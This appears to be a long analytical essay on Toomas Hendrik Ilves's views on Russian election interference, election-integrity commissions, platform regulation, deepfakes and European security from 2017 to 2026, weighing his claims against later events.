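Ilves had already suggested exploiting the Russian elite's fondness for the West to hurt an attacker without copying its methods. ERR News' *Ilves heard by US Congress committee on Russian meddling with elections* reports that in March 2017 he told Congress that governments could investigate money laundering in the places the elite favoured and stop them from enjoying their stolen wealth there. They could also keep the elite's children from studying in the West, which in practice means refusing them visas.

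Some members of Congress had similar ideas. When Ilves appeared before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in 2017, its senior Democrat, Eliot Engel, promoted a bill to sanction anyone who interfered in an American election from abroad (*Undermining Democratic Institutions and Splintering NATO*, 2017). That July, Congress passed a broader law with sanctions on Russian cyber operations. Ilves was still dissatisfied two years later, complaining in a Toronto talk summarised by Prima and Shuey (2019) that the West's own laws protected the illicit money Russian oligarchs had moved into its banks.

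Those laws are also part of what he wanted to defend. A government that respects property rights has to show that money was obtained illegally before confiscating it, and the oligarchs can afford good lawyers. Acting against relatives is even harder to justify. In 2023 an EU court annulled sanctions on the mother of Yevgeny Prigozhin, who had financed the Internet Research Agency, because the family tie was not a sufficient reason to punish her. Visa bans and asset freezes are easier to justify when they target the people responsible. Western governments used both against Russians on a huge scale after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The measures may have made interference in elections harder, but they did not deter Russia from continuing it.

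### What governments built instead

No government took up the cyber NATO, but several built parts of it. At their June 2018 summit, the leaders of the G7 countries created a Rapid Response Mechanism, through which they share information about foreign threats to democracy and look for ways to respond together. Canada coordinates it, and Japan's membership extends it beyond the Atlantic. It does not oblige its members to act.

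Ilves had named NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn as a possible starting point for his alliance. When he spoke there in 2018, it already included Finland, Sweden and Austria, which were not then in NATO, and Japan and Australia were preparing to join. South Korea joined in 2022, and Japan and Ukraine formally joined in 2023. The centre does research and training. According to Prima and Shuey, more than 1,000 participants from 30 countries practised against over 2,500 simulated attacks in its April 2019 exercise. The centre does not defend anyone's networks, and Ilves called it more of a think tank than an operational centre.

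The closest thing to mutual defence was a US programme. From 2018, US Cyber Command sent teams to partner countries, at their invitation, to search their networks for intruders and bring back samples of the intruders' malware. One team went to Estonia in 2020. This is close to the exchange Cohen had in mind, though it relied on bilateral agreements rather than a treaty. In 2019 the EU created a system of sanctions for cyberattacks. It used them in October 2020 against two Russian military intelligence officers over the hacking of the Bundestag, freezing their assets and banning them from travelling to the EU.

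These arrangements gave Ilves much of the practical cooperation he wanted. They also avoided the question of certifying members as democracies, which his plan never settled, because each group could pick its members case by case.

### A private commission on elections

While governments worked on these schemes, Ilves joined a private effort to protect elections, the Transatlantic Commission on Election Integrity (TCEI). Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former Danish prime minister and NATO secretary general, and Michael Chertoff, a former US secretary of homeland security, announced it in Washington in May 2018. Rasmussen's Alliance of Democracies Foundation created the commission, his consulting firm provided the first money, and Microsoft gave $300,000. "We don't need permission to establish this commission," Chertoff told reporters. Roll Call's *Former NATO, DHS Officials Launch Election Interference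 Commission* opens by crediting the United States, NATO and the EU with launching it, but the rest of the article shows that they did not.

VOA's *Transatlantic Commission to Focus on Election Meddling* lists 14 members, including Joe Biden, then a former vice president, the former Mexican president Felipe Calderón and the former British deputy prime minister Nick Clegg. The Berggruen Institute's *The Trans-Atlantic Commission on Election Integrity* also lists Ilves, then a fellow of the institute, and the Ukrainian businessman Victor Pinchuk. In its 2018 entry for the Paris Peace Forum, *Transatlantic Commission on Election Integrity*, the commission said it aimed to bridge divisions between political parties, between Europe and America, and between policymakers and technology groups.

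The election commission first met in Copenhagen on 21 and 22 June 2018. The Washington Times (2018) reported that its members afterwards accused governments of preparing for the last disinformation campaign instead of the next one. They recommended sending task forces to watch critical elections, starting with the Western Balkans in 2018 and Ukraine in 2019.

### The pledge

The TCEI also asked parties and candidates to sign a pledge. The Global Democracy Coalition's *The Pledge for Election Integrity* describes it as a commitment not to aid and abet those who seek to undermine democracy. It was meant to stop practices such as using stolen material, spreading fabricated or manipulated images, and colluding with foreign governments that try to manipulate an election.

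A pledge not to use stolen material is sensible, because a hack-and-leak operation does little damage if nobody uses what it yields. In 2016 Trump praised WikiLeaks at his rallies and read out the stolen emails. But if the pledge is voluntary, a candidate willing to do this can decline to sign, and then has an advantage over an opponent who did.

Politicians have nonetheless shown some restraint. In 2024 Iranian hackers stole documents from Trump's campaign and sent excerpts to people associated with Biden's, but US agencies found no sign that any of them replied. Nordot reported that before that year's European elections, the EU's main party groups promised not to use "falsified, fabricated, doxed or stolen data" or deceptive audio and video. The wording resembles the TCEI's, but there is no evidence that the parties or Biden's associates were following its example.

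### Ukraine in 2019

For Ukraine's presidential election of March and April 2019, the TCEI set up a task force with the Atlantic Council and Pinchuk's foundation. David Kramer, a former US assistant secretary of state, led it. Separate teams covered cyberattacks, disinformation and "kinetic" activity, meaning military action and other violence. Ukrainian groups monitored Russian television and traced its stories online.

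The task force found clear Russian interference, but not enough to affect the voting or the result. Hackers had broken into the network of Ukraine's election commission in 2014, but there was no major cyberattack in 2019. Ukraine's president credited the United States with helping to stop a DDoS attack on the commission that February. Russian outlets mostly claimed that the election would be rigged whoever won. They attacked the incumbent, Petro Poroshenko, somewhat more than his rivals, but the task force saw no strong push for any one candidate.

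This qualifies the theory Ilves had given Congress, that Russia interferes in elections to put friendly politicians into office. In Ukraine no friendly candidate had a realistic chance, so Russia's next best option was to discredit the election.

The finding that Russia did not change the outcome is plausible, since Volodymyr Zelensky won the second round with 73% of the vote. But the task force did not measure the effect on voters, and it had no dedicated monitoring of social media. It relied on The New York Times for information about a new tactic, in which Russians tried to rent the Facebook accounts of real Ukrainians. It also defined interference very broadly. Its most serious example was Russia's occupation of Crimea and part of the Donbas, which made voting extremely difficult for about 4.8 million people, nearly 16% of the electorate. The occupation gravely harmed Ukrainian democracy,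 but it resulted from a war that had begun five years earlier and is a poor guide to the kind of interference Western countries should expect.

### Deepfakes

Later in 2019 the commission turned to deepfakes, which are recordings made or altered with AI so that people appear to say or do things they never did. Fifteen technologists at the Aspen Tech Policy Hub, a training programme in California, wrote memos on how to prevent them. The commission then appointed two of the technologists, Erica Greene and Ora D. Tanner, as fellows, according to the Aspen Institute's *Aspen Tech Policy Hub members Erica Greene & Ora D. Tanner* (2019). Greene was to study how platforms could design their products to limit the danger, and Tanner how to teach the public about it. Rasmussen warned that the technology would multiply the effects of election interference "beyond imagination".

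A later survey by the Transatlantic Commission on Election Integrity and the National Task Force on Election Crises was less alarming. *Disinformation and Foreign Interference, Susceptibility and Resilience* (2024) looked at recent elections around the world and called the results of AI "relatively mixed". In Taiwan, a group close to the Chinese Communist Party posted an AI-generated recording of the businessman Terry Gou endorsing a candidate, and platforms quickly removed it. Fake videos of politicians and film stars circulated in India without any apparent effect on the result.

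The survey names one possible exception, Slovakia in 2023. Two days before the vote, unknown people posted a fake recording in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of the Progressive Slovakia party, seemed to discuss buying votes. Slovak media could not debunk it widely because the law restricts election coverage in the last 48 hours. In 2017, by contrast, a similar blackout had helped Macron by limiting discussion of the leak.

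The survey describes Šimečka's defeat as close and suggests that the recording may have swung the election. He lost by about five percentage points, and nobody has shown that the recording changed that many votes.

The 2024 survey shows that the TCEI was still active six years after its launch, but Ilves's part in its work is much less clear. The Berggruen Institute names him as a member and associates him with the June 2018 launch. The Ukraine report does not list him on its team, and the Aspen announcement quotes Rasmussen and another commissioner, Eileen Donahoe. It would therefore be wrong to treat the commission's findings as his.

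### Demands on the platforms

Ilves had a more visible role in a second commission, which Kofi Annan, the former UN secretary-general, convened in 2018 shortly before his death. Its members included Ilves and Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief. The Kofi Annan Commission published *Protecting Electoral Integrity in the Digital Age* in January 2020, and Ilves helped present it at the Munich Security Conference in February.

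Several of its 13 recommendations would have put legal obligations on social media companies. The commission wanted governments to make them disclose who paid for each political advertisement, how much it cost and whom it targeted, to make them give certified researchers access to data, and to fine them for failing to label automated accounts. It asked the platforms themselves to have people review posts that were spreading very quickly, and to sell political advertising only to those who had pledged to avoid deceptive practices. This restriction would have helped enforce the TCEI's pledge, which the commission endorsed, but it would also have let private companies decide during a campaign who had broken it. The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 later required large platforms to keep public archives of advertisements and to open data to approved researchers.

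The commission blamed social media less than Ilves often did. It concluded that polarisation and distrust existed before the platforms, though the platforms made them worse, and it also held politicians, consultants and traditional media responsible. It expected the worst problems in the poorer democracies of Africa, Asia and Latin America. To help them, it proposed standing teams of experts who could assist any election authority that asked. This was a more practical form of mutual aid than the cyber NATO.

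In Munich, Ilves connected these countries to the West through Cambridge Analytica, a British consultancy that had exploited the data of millions of Facebook users. He told von Hein (2020), in *Study*, that the firm had manipulated elections in the global south and, once its methods worked there, had brought them to Europe and America. The report's examples were Kenya's elections of 2013 and 2017, but the second came after the Brexit referendum and Trump's victory. It is also doubtful that the methods worked. In October 2020 Britain's data regulator reported that the firm had mostly used common techniques and had played no part in the Brexit campaign beyond some early enquiries.

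That September, Ilves joined the "Real Facebook Oversight Board", a group of critics that the journalist Carole Cadwalladr had helped organise. Its name mocked Facebook's official Oversight Board, which was set up to rule on the company's content decisions and had not yet started work. The critics had no power over Facebook and relied mainly on publicity. They planned "stunts, viral video, celebrity endorsement and skillful media management", according to a planning document obtained by Axios (*Facebook critics take on its Oversight Board*, 2020). Ilves was more modest. He told Estonian World (*Former Estonian president joins prominent Facebook critics*) that he had accepted an invitation to join and wanted to reduce the spread of disinformation, and that "mainly we can point it out".

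Computer Weekly's *Facebook critics launch 'Real Facebook Oversight Board'* lists the group's three demands for the American election that November. The group wanted Facebook to remove posts inciting violence, whoever wrote them. It also wanted Facebook to refuse advertisements that mentioned the result, and to label every ordinary post about the result "untrue and premature", until one candidate was clearly president-elect and the other had conceded. Facebook dismissed the group as "mostly long-time critics creating a new channel for existing criticisms". A week after the group's first press conference, Facebook announced that it would suspend all political advertising in the United States once the polls closed, but it had been tightening its rules since before the group appeared.

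The labelling demand was badly designed because it depended on the loser conceding. Trump never did, so if Facebook had followed the rule exactly, it would have had to keep labelling accurate reports of Biden's victory as untrue.

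## From election interference to sabotage: Ilves's statements from 2021 to 2026

In June 2021, Ilves thought Russia was more likely to corrupt a European country's politics than to invade it. In *Former president Ilves*, an article that Estonia's public broadcaster ERR published for the country's Victory Day, he wrote that cyberattacks and disinformation had made conventional war less likely, at least in Europe. Eight months later, Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which began the largest European war since 1945.

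His full sentence was milder than the summary at the top of the article. He said conventional war was less likely than other ways of changing a country's politics, and hacking has remained far more common than invasion. He was also thinking mainly of NATO members, where a government friendly to Russia could help it by vetoing collective defence or leaving the alliance. His example was Marine Le Pen, who he said had promised to take France out of NATO, although her 2017 programme promised only to leave its integrated military command. But Ukraine had been at war since 2014, and Russia had massed about 100,000 troops near its borders that April, so the claim applied poorly to Europe as a whole.

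That November he went further, saying in The Korea Herald's *Cyberwarfare era calls for security rethink* that cyberattacks might win a war by crashing a country's networks before anyone fired a bullet. Russia tried something like this just before it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, when its hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems, some of which the Ukrainian army relied on. Microsoft counted nearly 40 destructive attacks on Ukrainian systems in about six weeks. But Ukraine kept communicating and fighting, and missiles and drones have since done far more damage to its power grid than hackers have.

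By January 2022 Ilves was much more worried about an invasion. Russia had about 130,000 troops around Ukraine and was making demands that it knew NATO could not meet, so he concluded that it was "spoiling for a fight", according to Hudson Institute's *What's Next for Ukraine?*. But he suggested that Putin might settle for his new military hold on Belarus instead of invading. His best forecast was that perhaps four, seven or ten million people would flee, because Ukrainians could enter the EU without visas. About four million left within five weeks, and by the autumn the UN had recorded more than seven million refugees across Europe. He also repeated the consensus that Ukraine would lose, though he thought its combat veterans and Russia's badly trained conscripts would make a Russian victory harder than one would expect from the troop numbers.

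After Russia invaded Ukraine, Ilves claimed a little too much credit for predicting it. He told McLaughlin (2022), in *A former president of Estonia predicted Russia would invade Ukraine*, that no one had thought the war would happen "aside from a few nervous people like me", but the American and British governments had publicly warned of it for months beforehand.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine did not change Ilves's views at first. In an April 2022 NPR interview, *Former Estonian president speaks about the war in Ukraine*, he described the war as a proxy war and said that "the contested battlefield will be digital" in the wider conflict between autocracies and democracies. He also renewed his call for a cyber alliance not limited by geography.

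By December 2025 he had in effect reversed it. He told Mathiesen and Treufeld (2025), in *Interview with Toomas Hendrik Ilves*, that Europe faced a threat similar to the Cold War's, or perhaps worse, and needed to spend on defence accordingly. He put Cold War spending at 5 to 6% of GDP, but a few weeks later told ERR that Western Europe had spent around 4%. Across the EU, the difference would be hundreds of billions of euros a year.

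### Frightening governments

Ilves increasingly talked about Russian pressure on governments rather than voters. At NATO's summit in July 2024 he accused the alliance of a "wimpy fear of escalation", according to The Cipher Brief's *Former Estonian President*. He said the West was deterring itself by withholding weapons and forbidding Ukraine to use them against air bases deep inside Russia. He partly blamed "reflexive control", a Soviet concept he explained as scaring adversaries into doing what you want. Western leaders held back when Russian politicians and television guests talked about nuclear strikes, though Ilves thought a rational Russia would never carry out the threat.

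Later events partly support him. In November 2024 the United States let Ukraine fire American missiles into Russia. Putin loosened Russia's official conditions for using nuclear weapons and fired a new missile with a conventional payload at the city of Dnipro, but did not go further. However, the fear did not come only from Russian television. William Burns, who was CIA director at the time, has said there was a genuine risk of nuclear use in the autumn of 2022, when Russian forces were retreating. Ilves's confidence is also hard to reconcile with his statement to NPR two years earlier that Russia does not make decisions rationally.

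### Elections in 2024 and 2025

Foreign interference in elections continued while Ilves was talking about weapons and defence budgets. The case closest to the one he described in 2017 was Iran's theft of files from Donald Trump's campaign. According to a US indictment, three members of Iran's Revolutionary Guards broke into the email accounts of people close to the campaign in 2024. From July, someone calling himself "Robert" offered stolen files to Politico, The New York Times and The Washington Post. The files included a 271-page dossier on the weaknesses of JD Vance, Trump's running mate.

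All three outlets reported the hack but declined to publish the dossier, showing the restraint Ilves had found lacking in 2016. But the decision was easy, because the dossier consisted largely of things Vance had said in public and editors saw little news in it. Deciding whether to publish a truly damaging leak would be much harder. The freelance journalist Ken Klippenstein published the dossier in September, and the social network X suspended him and blocked links to it.

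In that election, Russia relied more on faked material than on stolen material. In October a video appeared to show someone in Pennsylvania tearing up ballots cast for Trump. Within a day, US agencies said that Russians had made it. In December the US Treasury sanctioned a Moscow organisation that it said had GRU support. The group used generative AI to write false stories for a network of at least 100 websites, and ran the AI on its own server so that foreign hosting companies could not shut it down.

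Călin Georgescu, a far-right critic of NATO whom most polls had put in single digits, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024 with 22.9% of the vote. He declared that he had spent nothing on his campaign. On 4 December the president released intelligence summaries describing some 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active in the two weeks before the vote, one user who had paid influencers $381,000, and more than 85,000 attempted cyberattacks on election systems. Neither stolen emails nor a fake story about an opponent played much part in the election. The Constitutional Court annulled it on 6 December, when Romanians abroad were already voting in the second round.

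The summaries showed a hidden and probably illegal campaign, but not who had run it. They compared its methods with Russian operations in Ukraine and Moldova and said the cyberattackers had the resources of a state, but included no evidence of Russian orders. Two weeks after the annulment, Romanian journalists reported that tax investigators had traced money for one of the TikTok campaigns to the National Liberal Party, a rival of Georgescu's. The party said somebody had hijacked its campaign. The Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, warned in January 2025 that courts should not annul elections on classified intelligence alone.

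In September 2025 Romania's chief prosecutor said investigators had found a Russian influence operation, and charged Georgescu over an alleged plot to seize power after the annulment. Georgescu denied the charges. Russia had a motive and very likely took part, but the public evidence in December 2024 was too thin to justify cancelling a national vote. The annulment also gave Russia something to exploit, because many Romanians saw it as the establishment refusing to accept defeat. The authorities barred Georgescu from the repeat election, which the pro-European Nicușor Dan won with 53.6% of the vote.

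The evidence is stronger in Moldova, where much of the interference consisted of bribery. Police said the network of Ilan Shor, a fugitive businessman living in Moscow, had sent $39 million to about 138,000 Moldovans in September and October 2024. Moldovans were then voting on whether to write the goal of EU membership into the constitution, and the Yes side won by about 10,500 votes. Nobody knows how many votes the money bought, because the ballot was secret and people could take the money and vote as they liked, but the margin was small enough for bribery to matter.

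Before Moldova's parliamentary election in September 2025, an undercover BBC reporter joined a network that offered people about $170 a month to post pro-Russian material. The organisers told recruits to write posts with ChatGPT, but sparingly, so that the posts would seem more natural. The BBC linked the network to at least 90 TikTok accounts with more than 23 million views in a country of 2.4 million people. Police also detained 74 people over an alleged plan for riots and said that training for it had taken place in Serbia. The governing pro-European party still won, with 50.2% of the vote and 55 of the 101 seats. In the last days of the campaign, the authorities had excluded two pro-Russian parties over alleged illegal funding, which may have protected the vote but also gave the losers a grievance.

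Ilves's basic claim about Russia's aims fits Moldova well, because Russia was trying to put friendlier politicians into office. His 2017 account of the method fits much less well, because paying voters and influencers does not require hacking, and journalists cannot stop it by refusing to print stolen documents.

### The United States withdraws

American agencies had attributed the Pennsylvania video quickly because they had people assigned to the task. The Trump administration removed many of them in 2025. In February the attorney general disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. The federal cybersecurity agency suspended staff who worked on election disinformation and stopped funding the network through which local election offices shared warnings. In April the State Department closed its office for countering foreign disinformation, and in August the director of national intelligence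 announced she would dismantle the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which had coordinated warnings about elections.

The administration argued that such offices had led platforms to censor Americans. There are good reasons to worry about officials pressing companies to delete lawful posts, but officials can tell the public that a video came from Russia without having anything deleted, and closing the offices ended both activities.

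The EU moved in the opposite direction in November 2025, when the European Commission presented its Democracy Shield. The measures include a network of fact-checkers, guidance on the use of AI in elections, and a European Centre for Democratic Resilience for sharing warnings about foreign manipulation. The centre, which is voluntary to join, is closer to the modest forum Ilves first imagined for his cyber NATO than to an alliance, and no equivalent of the American intelligence agencies supports it.

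By his own account, Ilves was slow to accept how much Washington was changing. In a spring 2025 Cipher Brief interview, *Plea from the Baltics as U.S. Pivots to Russia*, he said he had publicly played down others' worries about Trump's return. He said that after 35 years as a "transatlanticist", he had undergone "a Damascene conversion" and concluded that Europe needed a completely different approach to its security.

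Two weeks after the 2024 US election, *Europe on edge* (Ilves and Young, 2024) predicted that Trump would cut aid to Ukraine, press it to give up territory and put the Baltic states "within Putin's reach". The first two predictions proved correct. New American donations to Ukraine almost stopped in 2025, and that November the administration circulated a peace plan that would have recognised Crimea and the Donbas as Russian in practice.

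All this badly damages the prospects for a cyber NATO, which Ilves said in 2018 only the United States could create. No other country has the same mix of intelligence, cyber forces and technology companies. For about a week in March 2025, the United States also stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine to press it into peace talks. If an alliance depended on one country for warnings, its members could lose those warnings just as suddenly.

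### Reforming the EU

By early 2026, when Trump was demanding Greenland from Denmark, Ilves wanted the EU to provide much of what he had once expected from America. In ERR News' *Former president*, he said that Europe had neglected its own defence for 35 years, but added that Washington had resisted European attempts to act alone since 1998. Estonian World's *Europe must stop pretending “everything is fine” with the US* reports that his remedies included a permanent EU security council, a single capital market, more joint borrowing and fewer national vetoes. He also accused Mark Rutte, NATO's secretary general, of an "ostrich policy". Rutte's flattery of Trump had some success, though. After the two met that January, Trump dropped the tariffs he had threatened to impose on European countries over Greenland.

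These plans no longer include the worldwide membership that was central to the cyber NATO. The EU admits only European states, and some of its members would not have met his democratic criteria.

Ilves proposed taking away Hungary's vote. He told Mathiesen and Treufeld that Hungary and Slovakia seemed to be acting "like eager agents of Russia", and that withholding EU money from Hungary had not been enough. Article 7 of the EU treaty allows the other members to suspend a country's voting rights for serious breaches of the EU's values, but they must first agree unanimously that such breaches exist, so Slovakia could have blocked a suspension. Replacing unanimity with majority voting in foreign policy would also need unanimous consent.

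Hungary also complicates Ilves's theory that Russia uses interference to install friendly governments. Viktor Orbán came to power in 2010 by defeating an unpopular government in an election. No one has shown that Russian hacking or disinformation put him in office, and better defences against election interference would not have kept him out. He opposed sanctions and aid to Ukraine partly because of cheap Russian energy and domestic politics.

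### Refugees, sabotage and visas

In October 2025 Ilves spoke at a NATO-supported event at De Balie, a debating centre in Amsterdam. The month before, three Russian fighter jets had spent 12 minutes in Estonian airspace, according to De Balie's *At the frontline of Russia’s shadow war*. Ilves warned that Europe would face "the mother of all refugee crises" if Ukraine did not win, according to *At the frontline of Russia’s shadow war* by HCSS, a Dutch security institute. In December he said that about 30 million of the remaining 35 million Ukrainians would try to leave if Russia subjugated the country.

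This is much weaker than his 2022 forecast. A Russian conquest would surely drive out millions, but many people stay under occupation because they are old, poor or unwilling to leave their homes, as millions have in Crimea and the Donbas. Ukraine could also fail to win without being conquered. A ceasefire along the front line, for example, would leave most Ukrainians under their own government.

Ilves was calmer about the Baltic states. In August 2026, American media reported that the CIA's director had gone to Moscow to warn Russia against attacking a NATO member. Asked about the recent warnings of a Russian move against the Baltics, Ilves told Vakulina (2026), in *CIA boss Moscow trip was about Iran, not the Baltics*, "I think that's all spin." He saw no reason for Russia to risk war with NATO during a stalemate in Ukraine, especially as Finland, Sweden, Denmark and Poland would quickly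 join in. His argument is sensible, and Estonia's foreign minister also said the threat assessment had not changed. But the argument depends on the stalemate lasting, and it differs greatly from what Ilves and Young had written less than two years before.

Sabotage suits Russia because it is cheap, deniable and unlikely to bring NATO into a war. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, counted 12 Russian attacks in Europe in 2023 and 34 in 2024. In an interview published on 30 November 2026, Ilves criticised Europe's response (Euronews, 2026). Estonia was then preparing to close its road crossings with Russia after attempted sabotage against its defence industry. On 2 December, Estonia's foreign minister called for wider border closures (Euronews, *Russia is attacking Europe*, 2026).

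In an interview, Ilves complained that France, Spain and Italy had blocked a Danish proposal to stop issuing non-essential visas to Russians, according to *Три страны ЕС выступили против ограничений для россиян* (Berezhnaya, 2026), an article in the Ukrainian outlet Focus. Denmark made the proposal after saying it had foiled a plot, possibly involving Russian intelligence, to kill a Ukrainian rapper. It also wanted the EU to reject Russian passports without biometric data and to restrict entry for Russians who had fought in Ukraine. Five days before the interview, however, the European Commission had announced that it would stop recognising the non-biometric passports, examine tourist applications more strictly and tighten checks at the external border.

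In 2017 Ilves had wanted visa bans to punish the Russian elite and their families. A general ban would mostly affect ordinary travellers, including opponents of Putin, so it needs a strong security justification. The passport rule has one, because Russian intelligence officers have travelled to Europe under false names, and biometric data makes it harder for one person to use several identities. The case for stopping tourist visas is weaker, because Russia often hires non-Russian saboteurs online, and a ban on Russian tourists would not stop them. Lithuanian prosecutors said that a Ukrainian teenager set fire to an IKEA shop in Vilnius in 2024 for a promised €10,000 and a used BMW. Poland blamed two Ukrainians working for Russian intelligence for an explosion on a railway line in November 2025.
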